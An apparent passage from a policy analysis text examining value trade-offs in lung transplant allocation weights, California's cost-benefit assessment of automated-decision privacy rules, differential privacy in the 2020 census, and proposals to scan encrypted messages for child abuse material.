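Other faults took longer to find. Doctors had used a race-based estimate of kidney function that made Black patients seem healthier than they were, so many joined the waiting list late. The OPTN later credited them with the lost waiting time. Consultant Live reports on a 2026 study which found that this increased transplants for Black candidates without reducing them for other groups. With a fixed supply of organs, someone else must have waited longer, though the delay may be spread across too many people to detect. Neither this correction nor a formula for ranking patients can help people who never reach the list.

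Robinson observes that people in the kidney debate argued at length about age, while few noticed the boundaries of the local territories in which organs were first offered, even though waiting times could differ twentyfold between territories. In 2017 Miriam Holman, a New Yorker who urgently needed lungs, sued because lungs from a donor just across the border in New Jersey would have gone to a New Jersey patient, even one who needed them less.

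### How paired comparisons became lung weights

After the lawsuit, the OPTN replaced the territories for lungs with a circle of 250 nautical miles around the donor's hospital. This moved the problem to the edge of the circle. A patient 249 miles away could come before a much sicker one 251 miles away. Miller and Alcorn (2021), in *Establish Continuous Distribution of Lungs*, set out the replacement, which gives every patient a single score of up to 100 points:

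score = sum of (weight × rating) over all attributes.

An attribute is something that counts towards a patient's priority, such as urgency. Its rating, from 0 to 100%, is how strongly it applies to the patient, and its weight is the most points it can add.

To help set the weights, the OPTN invited patients, clinicians and the public to compare the attributes in pairs, a technique called the analytic hierarchy process (Alcorn 2020, *Continuous Distribution of Lungs*). A participant might compare treating the sickest first with giving children more access, then rate the preferred goal relative to the other from 1 (equally important) to 9 (extremely important).

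Suppose someone thinks urgency is three times as important as survival after the transplant and six times as important as short travel, and survival is twice as important as travel. The three weights must be in the ratio 6:2:1, or about 67%, 22% and 11%. Real answers are rarely so consistent. The standard method puts them in a grid A, in which each entry is the ratio between two goals, and finds the weights w that satisfy

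A × w = λ × w

for the largest possible number λ. Consistent answers give the exact ratios, and inconsistent ones give a compromise.

| Attribute | Old rules | Participants' answers | Weights adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency (expected survival without a transplant) | 7% | 18% | 25% |
| Expected survival after a transplant | 3% | 19% | 25% |
| Being under 18 | 4% | 22% | 20% |
| Being hard to match (blood type, antibodies, height) | 5% | 18% | 15% |
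| Having donated an organ while alive | none | 11% | 5% |
| Being near the donor's hospital | 81% | 10% | 10% |

The old rules had no explicit weights, so analysts estimated them from past rankings. The 81% weight for nearness is based on comparing a patient at the donor's hospital with one 4,415 nautical miles away. At realistic distances, nearness counted for far less, though still more than any other factor.

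The lung committee, made up mainly of transplant specialists, then tested different weights in simulations. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) used machine learning to show how much each change that advanced one goal would set back another. They found, for example, that raising the weight for children above 30% brought them no further benefit, and that a weight above 10% for blood type could leave patients with types A and AB worse off than the patients it was meant to help.

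| Simulated rules | Deaths on the waiting list | Median distance, nautical miles | Organs likely to fly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old rules | 435 | 195 | 81% |
| Urgency and survival equal, nearness 10% (adopted) | 260 | 353 | 79% |
| Urgency and survival equal, nearness 20% | 280 | 236 | 69% |
| Urgency twice survival, nearness 10% | 231 | 345 | 78% |

The old rules were well below the Pareto frontier on deaths and flights, since all three new versions improved both. Choosing between the new versions meant giving something up. Weighting urgency twice as heavily as survival would have led to 29 fewer predicted deaths on the waiting list, but the committee chose equal weights because they gave the best overall survival, including the years after transplant.

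The new score came into use in March 2023. The trade magazine RT reports that patients on the list became less likely to die or become too ill for a transplant. The most urgent 5% were three times less likely to die waiting than before the 2017 change. The review *Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation* (2026) also reports that early studies found more transplants and fewer deaths on the list. These are before-and-after comparisons, so other changes in transplant medicine may explain part of the improvement.

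### Whose weights they were

Only 196 people took part in the comparisons, spending an average of eight minutes on them. About 44% worked in transplant hospitals, and 31% were counted as patients, mostly transplant recipients and their relatives. The participants had volunteered, and Alcorn warned the committee that the exercise was not a public opinion survey.

The groups also disagreed. Staff of organ procurement organisations, which recover organs and offer them to hospitals, ranked priority for living donors first, while every other group ranked it last or second to last. When weighing urgency against survival, members of the general public gave urgency 36% of the weight and hospital professionals gave it 56%. In the table, each of six groups counts equally. Counting each person equally would have given hospital professionals the most influence.

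The final weights follow the participants' answers closely for children and nearness, but much less closely elsewhere. The combined weight for urgency and survival rose from 37% to 50%, and the weight for living donors fell by more than half. Miller and Alcorn justify the 25% weights for urgency and survival partly by stating that the community wanted each to be about a quarter of the score, although Alcorn's table gives 18% and 19%. They also say that participants gave hard-to-match patients a weight of about 40%, while the table gives 18%. The larger figures may come from a different way of counting the answers, but the paper that went to the board doesn't explain the difference.

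The adopted weights bind every transplant hospital. The committee and the board chose them, within limits set by federal law. The participants' answers were advisory, like the verdicts of the citizens' juries on explaining AI decisions.

The comments people left with their ratings may have influenced the committee more than the ratings themselves. Several people objected that the exercise measured survival over one year, and one called this "a false choice" because nobody has a lung transplant to gain just one year. Partly in response, the committee switched to survival over five years.

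### Corrections and an emergency change

The first fault appeared within months, when transplants for patients with blood type O fell. These patients can accept organs only from type O donors, while type O organs can go to almost anyone. The old rules had given priority to patients with the donor's exact blood type, and the new score dropped that priority. Neeraj Sinha, commenting on OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy*, writes that the simulations had underestimated the effect of this change. In September 2023 the OPTN gave type O patients the full five points for blood type, and their transplant rate improved.

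A larger dispute began in 2025. Organ procurement organisations are supposed to offer lungs to patients in the order of their scores, but in 2024 they placed about 15% of lungs out of order, partly to save time. A committee member calculated that working through the top 20 patients could take at least 11 hours, because hospitals have up to an hour to answer the first offer and half an hour for each further patient. HRSA found that skipping patients had become more common since the new score began, and wanted a simpler list with fewer distant hospitals near the top.

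According to the OPTN (2025) minutes, all 12 committee members who voted preferred to monitor the trend in skipping before changing the weights. Skipping had already fallen, and simulations suggested that more weight on nearness would slightly reduce transplants for children and for short patients, many of whom are women. When asked for a fallback, nine members chose a weight of 15% for nearness with a steeper distance scale, and three abstained. Three days later, the board adopted the fallback by 30 votes to two as an emergency measure, with public comment to follow (OPTN, 2025).

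The board had reason to act, because published weights have little effect if the people placing organs ignore the list, and the fall in skipping might have lasted only while officials were watching. It is harder to see why this was an emergency, since the change didn't take effect until May 2026. In a letter that February, the Lung Transplant Foundation (2026) and 17 other patient groups asked why the board had overridden its own experts and when the public would have a say. The change lapses after 12 months unless the board makes it permanent.

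### Two patients who change places

OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* (2025) gives the formulas from before and after the policy change, so anyone can work out who gains. Suppose Ana and Ben, two invented adults with blood type O, are both waiting for lungs. Without a transplant, Ana could expect to live 240 of the next 365 days and Ben 150. Both could expect to live four of the five years after a transplant. Ana's hospital is 50 nautical miles from the donor's, and Ben's is 1,000. The two are equal on the other attributes, which can be left out.

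The formula for urgency, where d is the number of days a patient can expect to live, is

points = weight × (25^(1 − d/365) − 1) / 24.

It rises steeply as d falls, so losing a day matters more to a patient who has few left. With a weight of 25, Ana gets 2.10 points and Ben gets 5.90. When the weight on nearness rose from 10% to 15%, every other weight shrank by about 6% to keep the total at 100%.

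| Points (Ana / Ben) | Nearness 10% | Nearness 15%, old distance scale | Nearness 15%, new distance scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 2.10 / 5.90 | 1.98 / 5.57 | 1.98 / 5.57 |
| Survival after transplant | 20.00 / 20.00 | 18.89 / 18.89 | 18.89 / 18.89 |
| Blood type | 5.00 / 5.00 | 4.72 / 4.72 | 4.72 / 4.72 |
| Nearness | 9.83 / 7.18 | 14.75 / 10.77 | 14.70 / 3.75 |
| Total | 36.93 / 38.08 | 40.34 / 39.95 | 40.29 / 32.93 |

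Under the earlier weights, Ben gets the lungs because he is sicker. Raising the weight on nearness alone puts Ana slightly ahead. The new distance scale makes a much bigger difference. A patient 1,000 miles away used to score 2.65 points less for nearness than one 50 miles away, and now scores 10.95 points less. Someone told only that the weight on nearness rose from 10% to 15% would badly underestimate the change.

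### Do numbers hide the values?

Critics of weighting say that it buries value judgements in technical detail, and Ben's case supports them. The weights are easy to find and discuss, but much of the decision depends on the scales, which few people will read. A scale can also include a value that nobody has listed. Age is not an attribute for adults, yet older patients tend to have lower expected survival and so get fewer points. Haytham Elgharably and Satish Chandrashekaran, the two directors of a lung transplant programme in Tampa, argued in their public comment that the score already disadvantages older people with scarred lungs, and that more weight on nearness would make this worse. The kidney planners had faced the same complaint about age nearly 20 years earlier.

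The best reply is that the old rules contained value judgements too, but they were harder to see. Nobody had voted to make distance the most important factor in who got lungs, and analysts had to reconstruct its weight from past rankings. Once the OPTN had published the weights, critics could say exactly what they would change, and others could dispute those specific changes. Sinha, for example, proposed that if nearness had to have five more points, they should come from the 20 points for children and not from the points for patients who are hard to match.

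But publication doesn't give critics any power over the result. Shortly before the comment period closed in July 2026, nearly 350 people had sent comments through the Lung Transplant Foundation, but the new weights had already been used to rank patients for about two months. The formulas are also hard to understand without help. Robinson found that the kidney documents, though public, made much more sense after a few minutes with somebody who had worked on them.

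The dispute has held up a similar score for kidneys. The kidney committee had worked on attributes, scales and public input, and had requested its first simulations, but by July 2025 the OPTN (2025) minutes listed the project as paused. HRSA's *A Year in Review* (2026) says the agency ordered the pause until the OPTN had dealt with organs placed out of order. Kidney patients therefore still depend on the 2014 approach, with later amendments. The delay gives officials time to learn from the lung score, but if a kidney score would bring similar benefits, some patients are missing out on them.

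### Better matching and more usable organs

Research can still reduce how much of one value we must give up for another, for example by finding ways to waste fewer organs. Okada (2026), in *Dynamic Pooling and Regional Participation in Deceased-Donor Organ Allocation*, models what happens when regions combine their waiting lists. In a small region, an organ may arrive when no suitable patient is waiting, and a week later a patient may need an organ when none is available. A combined list makes these mismatches less common, so more organs reach patients and every region can gain.

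But Okada also shows that a rule treating all patients alike can take so many organs from regions with plenty of donors that those regions end up worse off than before, which gives them a reason to refuse to join. The proposed remedy adjusts patients' priority so that no region loses more than a very small amount, but it gives up strictly equal treatment of patients across regions. The result comes from a mathematical model, not real transplants, but it shows that even a measure that produces more usable organs can create a new conflict between values.

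Better transport and preservation could also reduce the conflict between nearness and urgency. HRSA (2026) is working to track organs and collect better data on failed deliveries. One participant in the lung exercise pointed out that distance should matter less as hospitals increasingly use machines that keep lungs warm and working outside the body. If lungs could travel 1,000 miles as safely and cheaply as 50, there would be little reason to rank Ana ahead of Ben.

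None of this would settle whether the lungs should go to Ben or to a healthier patient who would live longer with them. A 10% increase in transplants from deceased donors would help about 4,000 more people a year, but more than 100,000 are on the waiting list.

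## California's rules on automated decisions: what cost-benefit analysis leaves out

The transplant planners turned competing values into weights. Governments more often turn them into money. In California, an agency that proposes a rule with an economic impact above $50 million in a year has to publish an estimate of the costs and benefits. The California Privacy Protection Agency did this in August 2024 for a package of privacy rules. Voters had created the agency in 2020, and the law told it to write rules on 21 topics. The package had three main new parts:

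- **Cybersecurity audits.** Businesses that handle a lot of personal data would have their security checked every year.
- **Risk assessments.** Before selling personal data or using it in certain other ways, a business would write down the benefits and the risks to people's privacy. It could not go ahead if the risks were greater.
- **Automated decisions.** A business would have to tell people before it used automated technology to make a significant decision about them, such as whether to offer them a job or a loan. In many cases they could opt out, and they could ask how the system had reached its result.

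### The official estimate

*Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment* (Behnke, Chang and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the package would apply to 52,326 businesses and cost them $3.5 billion in the first year. The audits accounted for $2.0 billion of this, the rules on automated decisions for $835 million, updates to older privacy rules for $369 million and the risk assessments for $207 million. The 2027 to 2030 figures below come from the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Major Regulations Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment Summary* (2024). The 2036 cost is the low end of the estimated range for continuing costs, which Behnke and colleagues expected to fall over time.

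| Year | Costs, $ billion | Measured benefits, $ billion |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| 2028 | 0.9 | 2.2 |
| 2029 | 0.9 | 3.4 |
| 2030 | 0.8 | 5.1 |
| 2036 | about 0.5 | 66.3 |

The estimated cost of the rules on automated decisions is a rough guess. Behnke and colleagues assumed that a software developer paid $91.14 an hour would need 240 to 360 hours to make a business compliant, or $21,874 to $32,810 per business. They did not know how many businesses made such decisions, so they calculated the total for 25%, 50% and 100% of the 52,326 businesses and averaged the three results.

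All the measured benefits come from a reduction in seven types of cybercrime, including ransomware, identity theft and corporate data breaches. Behnke and colleagues projected the losses that Californians report to the FBI, multiplied them by five because only about 20% of the victims of one ransomware group had reported the crime, and assumed that the rules would prevent 12.6% of the total. For 2027 this gives

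$2.4 billion × 5 × 0.126 = $1.5 billion.

The 12.6% comes from an IBM survey in which data breaches cost more at organisations that often broke security regulations. This difference between two groups of organisations is weak evidence of what an annual audit would achieve.

Behnke and colleagues credited these savings to the audits and risk assessments together. They had no data to estimate the benefits of the rules on automated decisions, so those rules appear in the totals only as a cost.

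### An error in the forecast

The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the rules, hired two consultants to check the estimate. Genest and Williams (2024), in *Comments on August 2024 CPPA SRIA*, found a mistake in how it projected crime. Reported losses from corporate data breaches had grown by about 529% between 2016 and 2023. Behnke and colleagues divided this by eight to get 66% a year, and then compounded that rate into the future. But compounding 66% for seven years turns a $100 loss into about $3,490, when growth of 529% would make it only $629. The correct rate is 30% a year, which gives 529% growth when compounded over the seven years.

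With corrected rates, Genest and Williams put the reported losses in 2036 at $9.2 billion instead of $105.2 billion, and the savings at $6.7 billion instead of $66.3 billion. By the same steps, though, losses of $9.2 billion would give savings of about $5.8 billion. Either savings figure is still more than ten times the estimated cost in that year, so the error in the rates alone doesn't support their conclusion that the rules would probably cause a net loss.

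Genest and Williams rely on two further arguments for that. The first is that audits may not prevent much crime. They found only two studies in the assessment's bibliography that tested anything close to this, and one of them found no evidence that strong auditing led to fewer successful attacks. Behnke and colleagues had cited the same study for its finding that better audits are associated with more mature risk management. The second argument is that the assessment left out the largest costs, such as running a separate process for everyone who opts out, losing advertising income and slowing innovation. Genest and Williams think these could reach billions of dollars, but they acknowledge that the costs are hard to quantify, and they give no full estimate.

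The California Department of Finance (2024), which reviewed the analysis for the state, did not mention the error. It broadly accepted the method, though it asked why the rules would raise investment across the state by nearly 36% by 2036.

### Privacy, autonomy and fairness in words

Behnke and colleagues wrote that the "vast majority" of the expected benefits could not be quantified, and described them in several pages of prose. They treated privacy mainly as sparing people the fear and stress of having their data stolen. They treated autonomy as control over personal information, including the ability to opt out and to find out how a business reached a decision, and fair treatment as less discrimination in hiring, lending and housing.

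The prose often recasts these values as commercial ones. For instance, less biased hiring is supposed to produce a more diverse workforce with higher productivity and lower turnover, and better privacy is supposed to win customers' trust and increase sales. These effects may be real, but an applicant rejected by a biased system has grounds for complaint even if the employer's productivity doesn't suffer.

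The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Economic and Fiscal Impact Statement*, completed in 2025, describes the unmeasured benefits as much more significant than the unmeasured costs. It gives no calculation or evidence for this, and it is hard to see how anyone could check it.

### Narrower rules in 2025

In May 2025 the agency published a revised text, and the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* explains each change. The main ones that affect automated decisions and risk assessments are these:

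| | Proposal of 2024 | Final rules of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | Systems that replace human decisions or substantially help people make them | Systems that decide without human involvement |
| Decisions | Included insurance, criminal justice and essential goods | Finance, housing, education, work and healthcare |
| Profiling for advertising | People could opt out | Not included |
| Hiring systems | Exempt from the opt-out if the business had evaluated the system and put safeguards in place | Exempt if the system works for its purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate |
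| Activities whose privacy risks outweigh their benefits | Forbidden | Restricting them is the goal of a risk assessment |

An employee who approves whatever the system recommends doesn't count as human involvement. The reviewer has to understand the output, look at other relevant information and have the authority to change the decision. The agency also dropped a rule requiring businesses to check that systems for recognising faces or emotions work and do not discriminate. In one change that helps consumers, a business must now tell them how it will decide their case if they opt out.

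These changes and some new assumptions halved the estimated cost over ten years. The agency did not break down its earlier total, so the first column below uses the midpoint of each range in the 2024 assessment. These midpoints add up to almost exactly the published total of $9.725 billion.

| Part | Ten-year cost, 2024 | Ten-year cost, 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity audits | $6.2 billion | $3.4 billion | −45% |
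| Automated decisions | $2.5 billion | $0.4 billion | −82% |
| Risk assessments | $0.6 billion | $0.6 billion | almost none |
| Updates to older rules | $0.4 billion | $0.3 billion | −11% |
| Total | $9.7 billion | $4.8 billion | −50% |

Some of the saving comes only from changes in how officials estimated the costs. They decided that existing law already required part of the security work, so they stopped counting it as a cost of the audits. They also estimated, from their own "knowledge and expertise", that the rules on automated decisions would now apply to 10% of the businesses, or 5,233.

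The estimated benefits rose from $186 billion over ten years to $282 billion, although the agency had removed protections and delayed the audits. The earlier forecast put savings at $66.3 billion in its final year, 2036, and the new one puts them at $111 billion in its final year, 2037. That is a 67% increase for one extra year, close to the growth rate that Genest and Williams had criticised. The agency seems to have kept the faulty method and shifted the forecast one year later.

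The official comparison with the alternatives is no more reliable. The final rules supposedly cost less than a less strict version ($7.8 billion) and bring more benefits than a stricter one ($186 billion). Officials probably updated the figures for the rules they adopted but not for the alternatives.

The California Privacy Protection Agency's board adopted the rules on 24 July 2025. According to the agency's *CCPA Updates, Cybersecurity Audits, Risk Assessments, Automated Decisionmaking Technology (ADMT), and Insurance*, the state's Office of Administrative Law approved them that September and they took effect on 1 January 2026. Businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the part on automated decisions, so as of December 2026 there is no evidence of how many people will opt out. Audit deadlines run until April 2030. FPF (2025), a privacy think tank, calls the new obligations extensive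 even after the cuts.

### Did the unmeasured values lose because nobody had measured them?

There is some evidence that they did. The part of the package with costs but no measured benefits shrank the most. In the comments published by the California Privacy Protection Agency, one opponent cited the $3.5 billion in urging the agency to withdraw the rules, while one supporter wrote about consent, discrimination and human rights and gave no figures.

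The published totals put the original package's benefits at $186 billion and its costs at $9.7 billion, so officials who followed only the totals would have had no reason to cut it. The agency also simplified and delayed the audits, even though they had a measured benefit.

Other pressures explain the changes at least as well. CalChamber (2025) argued that the agency was exceeding its legal authority and interfering with the legislature's and governor's work on automated decisions. Governor Gavin Newsom wrote to the agency in April 2025 to support narrower rules. Officials said they wanted to make the rules simpler for businesses and closer to those in Europe and Colorado, and that they might extend them later. The cuts did not satisfy the opponents. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Public Comment on CCPA Updates, Cyber, Risk, ADMT, and Insurance Regulations* (2025) still warned of harm to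 growth and innovation, and the California Privacy Protection Agency's *FSOR Appendix B* rejects a complaint that the new definition of automated technology is too broad.

The lack of a dollar figure for autonomy probably made the rules on automated decisions easier to cut, but it doesn't seem to have been the main reason. A figure would not have answered the objection that the agency lacked the authority to protect autonomy.

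### Vague and incommensurable values

An agency has to define control over personal data before it can put a price on it. It could count how many people opt out, but some people value having the choice without ever using it, and others click the link without understanding it. The philosophers Anna Alexandrova and Daniel Haybron argue in *High-Fidelity Economics* (2011) that economists' measures often fail to represent what people actually care about. California's assessment is a clear example. Behnke and colleagues concluded that the "benefits of stronger protections for consumers' privacy" would far outweigh the costs, but their figure measures the money businesses would avoid losing to criminals. It leaves out customers' control over what companies do with their data, and a company that prevented every theft could still use the data in ways its customers would hate.

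A deeper problem is that some values may be incommensurable, meaning that no common scale can measure them. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the philosopher Joseph Raz calls two options incommensurable if neither is better than the other and they are not equally good. To test for this, suppose an official compares the 2024 proposal, which gives people more control, with the final rules on automated decisions, which cost about $2 billion less, and cannot say that either is better. If the two were equal, saving another $1,000 would make the final rules better. If the official still can't rank them with that extra saving, they were not equal.

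The official still doesn't have to choose at random, because people can often compare things without a common unit, as the philosopher Ruth Chang points out. A rule that saved businesses one dollar and took away everyone's control over their data would plainly be worse than either version. In *The Possibility of Parity* (2002), she argues that two options can be "on a par", meaning that they are comparable even though neither is better and they aren't equal. Officials can therefore rule out the bad options and give reasons for choosing among the others. But they can't calculate the right choice, and the agency's claim of $277 billion in net benefits doesn't show how much control to give up for $2 billion.

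### Willingness to pay

Economists usually fill a gap like California's by estimating how much people would pay for the missing benefit, but people with more money can pay more. If a wealthy tenant would pay $100 to have a person review a landlord's automated decision, and a poor tenant could afford only $5, the analysis would give the wealthy tenant's interest 20 times as much weight. Yet the poor tenant may have far more to lose from being refused.

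Behnke and colleagues avoided the usual form of this problem because they did not estimate willingness to pay for privacy, but the problem still affects the benefits they measured. A fraud that takes $1 million from a company counts 1,000 times as much as an identity theft that takes $1,000 from someone who then can't pay the rent.

The value people put on privacy also depends on whether they already have it. In *What Is Privacy Worth?* (2013), Alessandro Acquisti, Leslie John and George Loewenstein gave shoppers either an untraceable $10 gift card or a $12 card linked to their name, and offered to swap it for the other kind. About half of those who started with the untraceable card kept it, giving up $2 for privacy, but only about one in ten of those who started with the $12 card switched. An agency that used such figures would have to decide whether people already own their privacy or must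 buy it, which the law is supposed to settle. The California Privacy Protection Agency also noted, in its initial reasons for the rules, that cognitive biases can make consumers poor judges of risk.

### Prices that change attitudes

The policy scholar Steven Kelman argued in *Cost-Benefit Analysis: An Ethical Critique* (1981) that putting a price on something can itself reduce its value. A society shows special respect for something by declaring it not for sale, and pricing it undermines that respect. Raz makes the related point that someone who would give up a friend for the right sum doesn't fully understand what a friend is.

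Experimental evidence supports the idea that prices can change behaviour. Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini reported in *A Fine Is a Price* (2000) that when Israeli day-care centres began fining parents who collected their children late, more parents came late, and they continued to do so after the centres dropped the fine. But those parents paid the fine themselves, and a figure in a government document that few people read may have no such effect. California's case provides no evidence either way, because the agency never put a price on privacy.

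### Hidden judgements and hidden losers

Many choices in the assessment look technical but depend on a view about whose interests count. Behnke and colleagues left out the costs to businesses without employees in California, even though some of them might stop selling there. They also assumed that all businesses already obey existing laws against unfair practices. They counted the ban on activities whose risks outweigh their benefits as costing nothing, because no law-abiding business would be carrying out such activities. Genest and Williams object that the assessment assumes businesses will hardly change their behaviour when it estimates costs, but will change a great deal when it estimates benefits. Their objection seems right, although it applies more to the risk assessments than to the audits, which would be new work for many businesses.

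A total can also hide who loses and who gains. The assessment predicts 98,000 fewer jobs in the first year and 241,000 more by 2036, but a person who loses a job in 2027 is not compensated when somebody else finds one nine years later. The Department of Finance asked for a breakdown by industry for this reason. Behnke and colleagues themselves warned against reading too much into the totals, because the costs and benefits fall on different people.

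The problem is clearest in the 2025 revision. Insurance applicants lost the proposed right to opt out of automated decisions, and the official benefits rose by $96 billion. The calculation had never included these applicants, so nobody made a mistake by leaving them out. Nothing in it could prompt anyone to ask Nussbaum's tragic question, whether every available option wrongs somebody.

### The case for counting

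Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar who oversaw federal regulation under President Obama, defends cost-benefit analysis in *The Cost-Benefit Revolution* (2018). He argues that officials who refuse to estimate costs and benefits still have to decide, and will rely on intuition, react to whatever disaster is in the news or defer to the best-organised interest group. Making the estimates leads them to look for effects they would otherwise overlook. The analysis can also support regulation. In 1985, an analysis of the health benefits helped persuade the Reagan administration, which was generally hostile to new rules, to remove most of the lead from petrol.

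California's experience supports part of this defence. Because Behnke and colleagues published their formula for growth, their opponents could find the mistake and show how much it mattered. Nobody can test the claim that the unmeasured benefits are "much more significant" in this way. The defence is weaker on interest groups, because the estimate did not keep them out of the decision and gave them a large number to use in their letters.

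Sunstein accepts that some benefits have no reliable price. For these he recommends break-even analysis, which means calculating how large an unmeasured benefit would have to be to justify a known cost. In *The Limits of Quantification* (2014), he discusses rules that require buildings to have more accessible toilets. Officials could not price the dignity of people who use wheelchairs, but they calculated that one requirement would be justified if it made each visit worth about five cents more to those people, and they were confident that it did.

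The same can be done for California's final rules on automated decisions, which are expected to cost $447.7 million over ten years. The assessment counts all 39.1 million Californians as beneficiaries, so the rules break even if

$447.7 million / 39.1 million = $11.44 per person,

or about $1.14 a year. Most people would probably think that being able to learn how a machine judged them, and often to refuse its judgement, is worth that much.

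Averages like this can make almost any rule look cheap, so it helps to redo the calculation for the people the rules directly protect. Suppose a wrongful refusal of a job, a loan or a home does $10,000 of harm. To break even, the rules would have to prevent about 44,770 wrongful refusals in ten years, or a little under one a year for each of the 5,233 businesses. That seems plausible for a large bank or employer that makes thousands of decisions, but doubtful for a firm that makes 20. If Genest and Williams are right about the missing costs and the true cost is five times as high, each business would have to prevent more than four a year.

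The ten-year cost for each covered business was about $83,000 under the 2024 proposal and is about $86,000 under the narrower final rules. The total cost fell because the agency exempted businesses, but each remaining business must prevent about as much harm as before for the rules to be worthwhile. The narrower rules are therefore better value only if decisions made without human involvement do more harm than the decisions the agency exempted. Officials called decisions without human involvement a higher-risk use but offered no measurements.

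Break-even analysis still requires some pricing, since someone has to judge that control is worth more than $1.14 or that a wrongful refusal does $10,000 of harm. But a rough minimum is enough, and others can see the figure and dispute it. The method is most useful when the threshold is very low or very high. When reasonable people could put the benefit on either side of the threshold, as they could if each business had to prevent four wrongful refusals a year, officials still have to judge whether the benefit exceeds it.

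### How much privacy to give up for an accurate census

The most formal attempt to find the right balance between privacy and another value is *An Economic Analysis of Privacy Protection and Statistical Accuracy as Social Choices* (2019), which concerns the US census. John Abowd, then the chief scientist of the Census Bureau, wrote it with the economist Ian Schmutte.

The Census Bureau publishes detailed tables about small areas, and someone can combine them to work out individual people's answers. When the bureau's researchers tried this on the 2010 census, they confirmed the identities of about 52 million people, or 17% of the population. The bureau can prevent this by adding random errors to the tables, but that makes the tables less accurate.

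A technique called differential privacy measures the protection with a number, the privacy-loss parameter ε (epsilon). Take two sets of census records that are identical except for one person's answers. For any result the bureau might publish,

probability of the result with one set ≤ e^ε × probability of the result with the other.

If ε is 0.1, changing one person's answers can make any result at most about 1.1 times as likely, so the tables reveal very little about that person. The limit is 2.7 times if ε is 1, and 148 times if ε is 5. A standard way to protect a simple count is to add random noise with a variance of 2/ε². The typical error is then about 14 people when ε is 0.1 and 1.4 when ε is 1.

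These formulas describe a Pareto frontier between privacy and accuracy. Abowd and Schmutte's rule for choosing a point on it comes from the economics of public goods. Everybody gets the same tables and the same ε, so the rule adds up the value each person puts on accuracy and privacy. The best point is where the accuracy gained from a slightly higher ε is worth exactly as much, in total, as the privacy lost.

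A simplified example shows how this works. Suppose that each unit of variance in a count costs society A dollars, because governments send money to the wrong places, and each unit of ε costs B dollars in lost privacy. The total cost is

2A/ε² + B × ε,

which is lowest when ε = (4A/B)^(1/3). If A is $250 million and B is $1 billion, the best ε is 1. If people value privacy eight times as much, it falls to 0.5.

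The mathematics determines the shape of the frontier, but not A or B. Abowd and Schmutte could learn something about A from how people use the statistics. The federal government, for example, uses child poverty estimates to divide money among school districts, so an error moves money from one district to another. Reliable evidence about B was much scarcer. They concluded that further progress would require a better understanding of what people would pay for privacy and for accuracy. Finding that out raises the earlier problems with willingness to pay, including the one with the gift cards.

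The Census Bureau set its ε for 2020 by releasing several rounds of test tables and asking people who use census data to examine them, rather than by estimating A and B. A committee of senior officials then chose the value. Early tables had an ε of 4.5. After demographers, local governments, tribal nations and voting rights groups reported errors that would matter to them, the bureau raised ε to 12.2 in April 2021 and then, that June, to 19.61, of which 17.14 was for data about people and the rest for data about housing. Officials wanted the data to be usable for drawing electoral districts. Their standard was that in at least 95% of areas with 500 or more people, the published share of the largest racial or ethnic group should be within five percentage points of the share the bureau had counted.

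With an ε of 17.14, the formula allows a result to be about 28 million times as likely with one person's answers as with another's, which is a very weak guarantee. The real protection is probably much stronger, because this is a worst-case limit and the bureau spread the total ε over a very large number of tables, but nobody knows exactly how much stronger. Some critics thought the bureau had given up most of the promised privacy, while others complained that the figures for small areas were still too inaccurate to use.

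The process favoured accuracy, which a correct estimate of A and B might not have done. A town could compare the test tables with its own records and show officials the mistakes, but nobody could identify a particular person who would be safe with an ε of 4.5 and exposed with one of 19.61.

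## Scanning encrypted messages: laws that wait for a technical solution

The US Census Bureau eventually had to choose how much privacy to give up. British lawmakers have put off a similar choice, between keeping messages private and protecting children from sexual abuse, until engineers find a technology that does both. European lawmakers have been arguing about the same choice since 2022.

Apps such as Signal and WhatsApp use end-to-end encryption, which means the sender's phone scrambles each message so that only the recipient's phone can unscramble it. The company carrying the message can't read it, and neither can a criminal or a police officer who intercepts it. The company also can't check messages for images of child abuse, which many companies do on services without this encryption.

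### How a phone would scan messages

One proposed solution is client-side scanning, in which software on the user's phone checks a message before it is encrypted or after it is decrypted. *Bugs in our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021), a critique by 14 security researchers, describes two ways of doing this.

The first finds copies of known images. Software turns a picture into a short code, called a perceptual hash, which stays nearly the same if someone resizes the picture or saves it in another format. Organisations such as the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) in Britain and the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) in the United States are legally allowed to keep abuse images, and they supply lists of hashes. The phone compares each picture's hash with the list. A match would probably go through a second automated check on the company's server, then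 to a human reviewer, and then to the police.

New abuse images aren't on any list, so finding them takes an AI classifier trained on examples to tell them from innocent ones. Detecting grooming, in which an adult befriends a child online to abuse them, takes a text classifier. Simpler methods, such as keyword searches, do badly with text. Europol, the EU's police agency, searches for about 5,000 words, including slang for drugs and guns. Abelson and colleagues expect a similar search on everyone's phone to flag many law-abiding hunters, gun collectors and writers.

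### Apple's plan of 2021

In August 2021 Apple announced a system that would look for known abuse images among the photos people back up to its iCloud service. It did not cover messages, but it was the first concrete design for scanning on this scale, and Apple built in several protections:

- The list would contain only images supplied by child-safety organisations in at least two jurisdictions.
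- Apple would learn nothing about a user's matches until there were 30 of them.
- Its server would then check the matches with a second, secret hash function.
- An employee would look at low-resolution copies before Apple reported anyone.

That same month, researchers extracted an early version of the hash function from Apple's software. Others then published tools for making a picture whose hash matches that of a different picture. Apple delayed the launch and later dropped the plan, which Tsai (2025), in *EU Council Approves New “Chat Control” Mandate*, dates to December 2022. Apple kept a separate feature that warns children when they are about to send or receive a naked picture.

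### What is at stake

*Thoughts on Child Safety on Commodity Platforms* (Levy and Robinson, 2022), written by two technical directors at British intelligence and cybersecurity agencies, has the best figures on the child-protection side. NCMEC received 29.4 million reports in 2021, but many concerned images that people had shared in disgust or as a bad joke. It passed 102,842 reports to Britain's National Crime Agency, which sent 20,038 on to local police. That year, British police arrested or interviewed more than 6,500 people over offences related to child abuse, and the authorities safeguarded more than 8,700 children.

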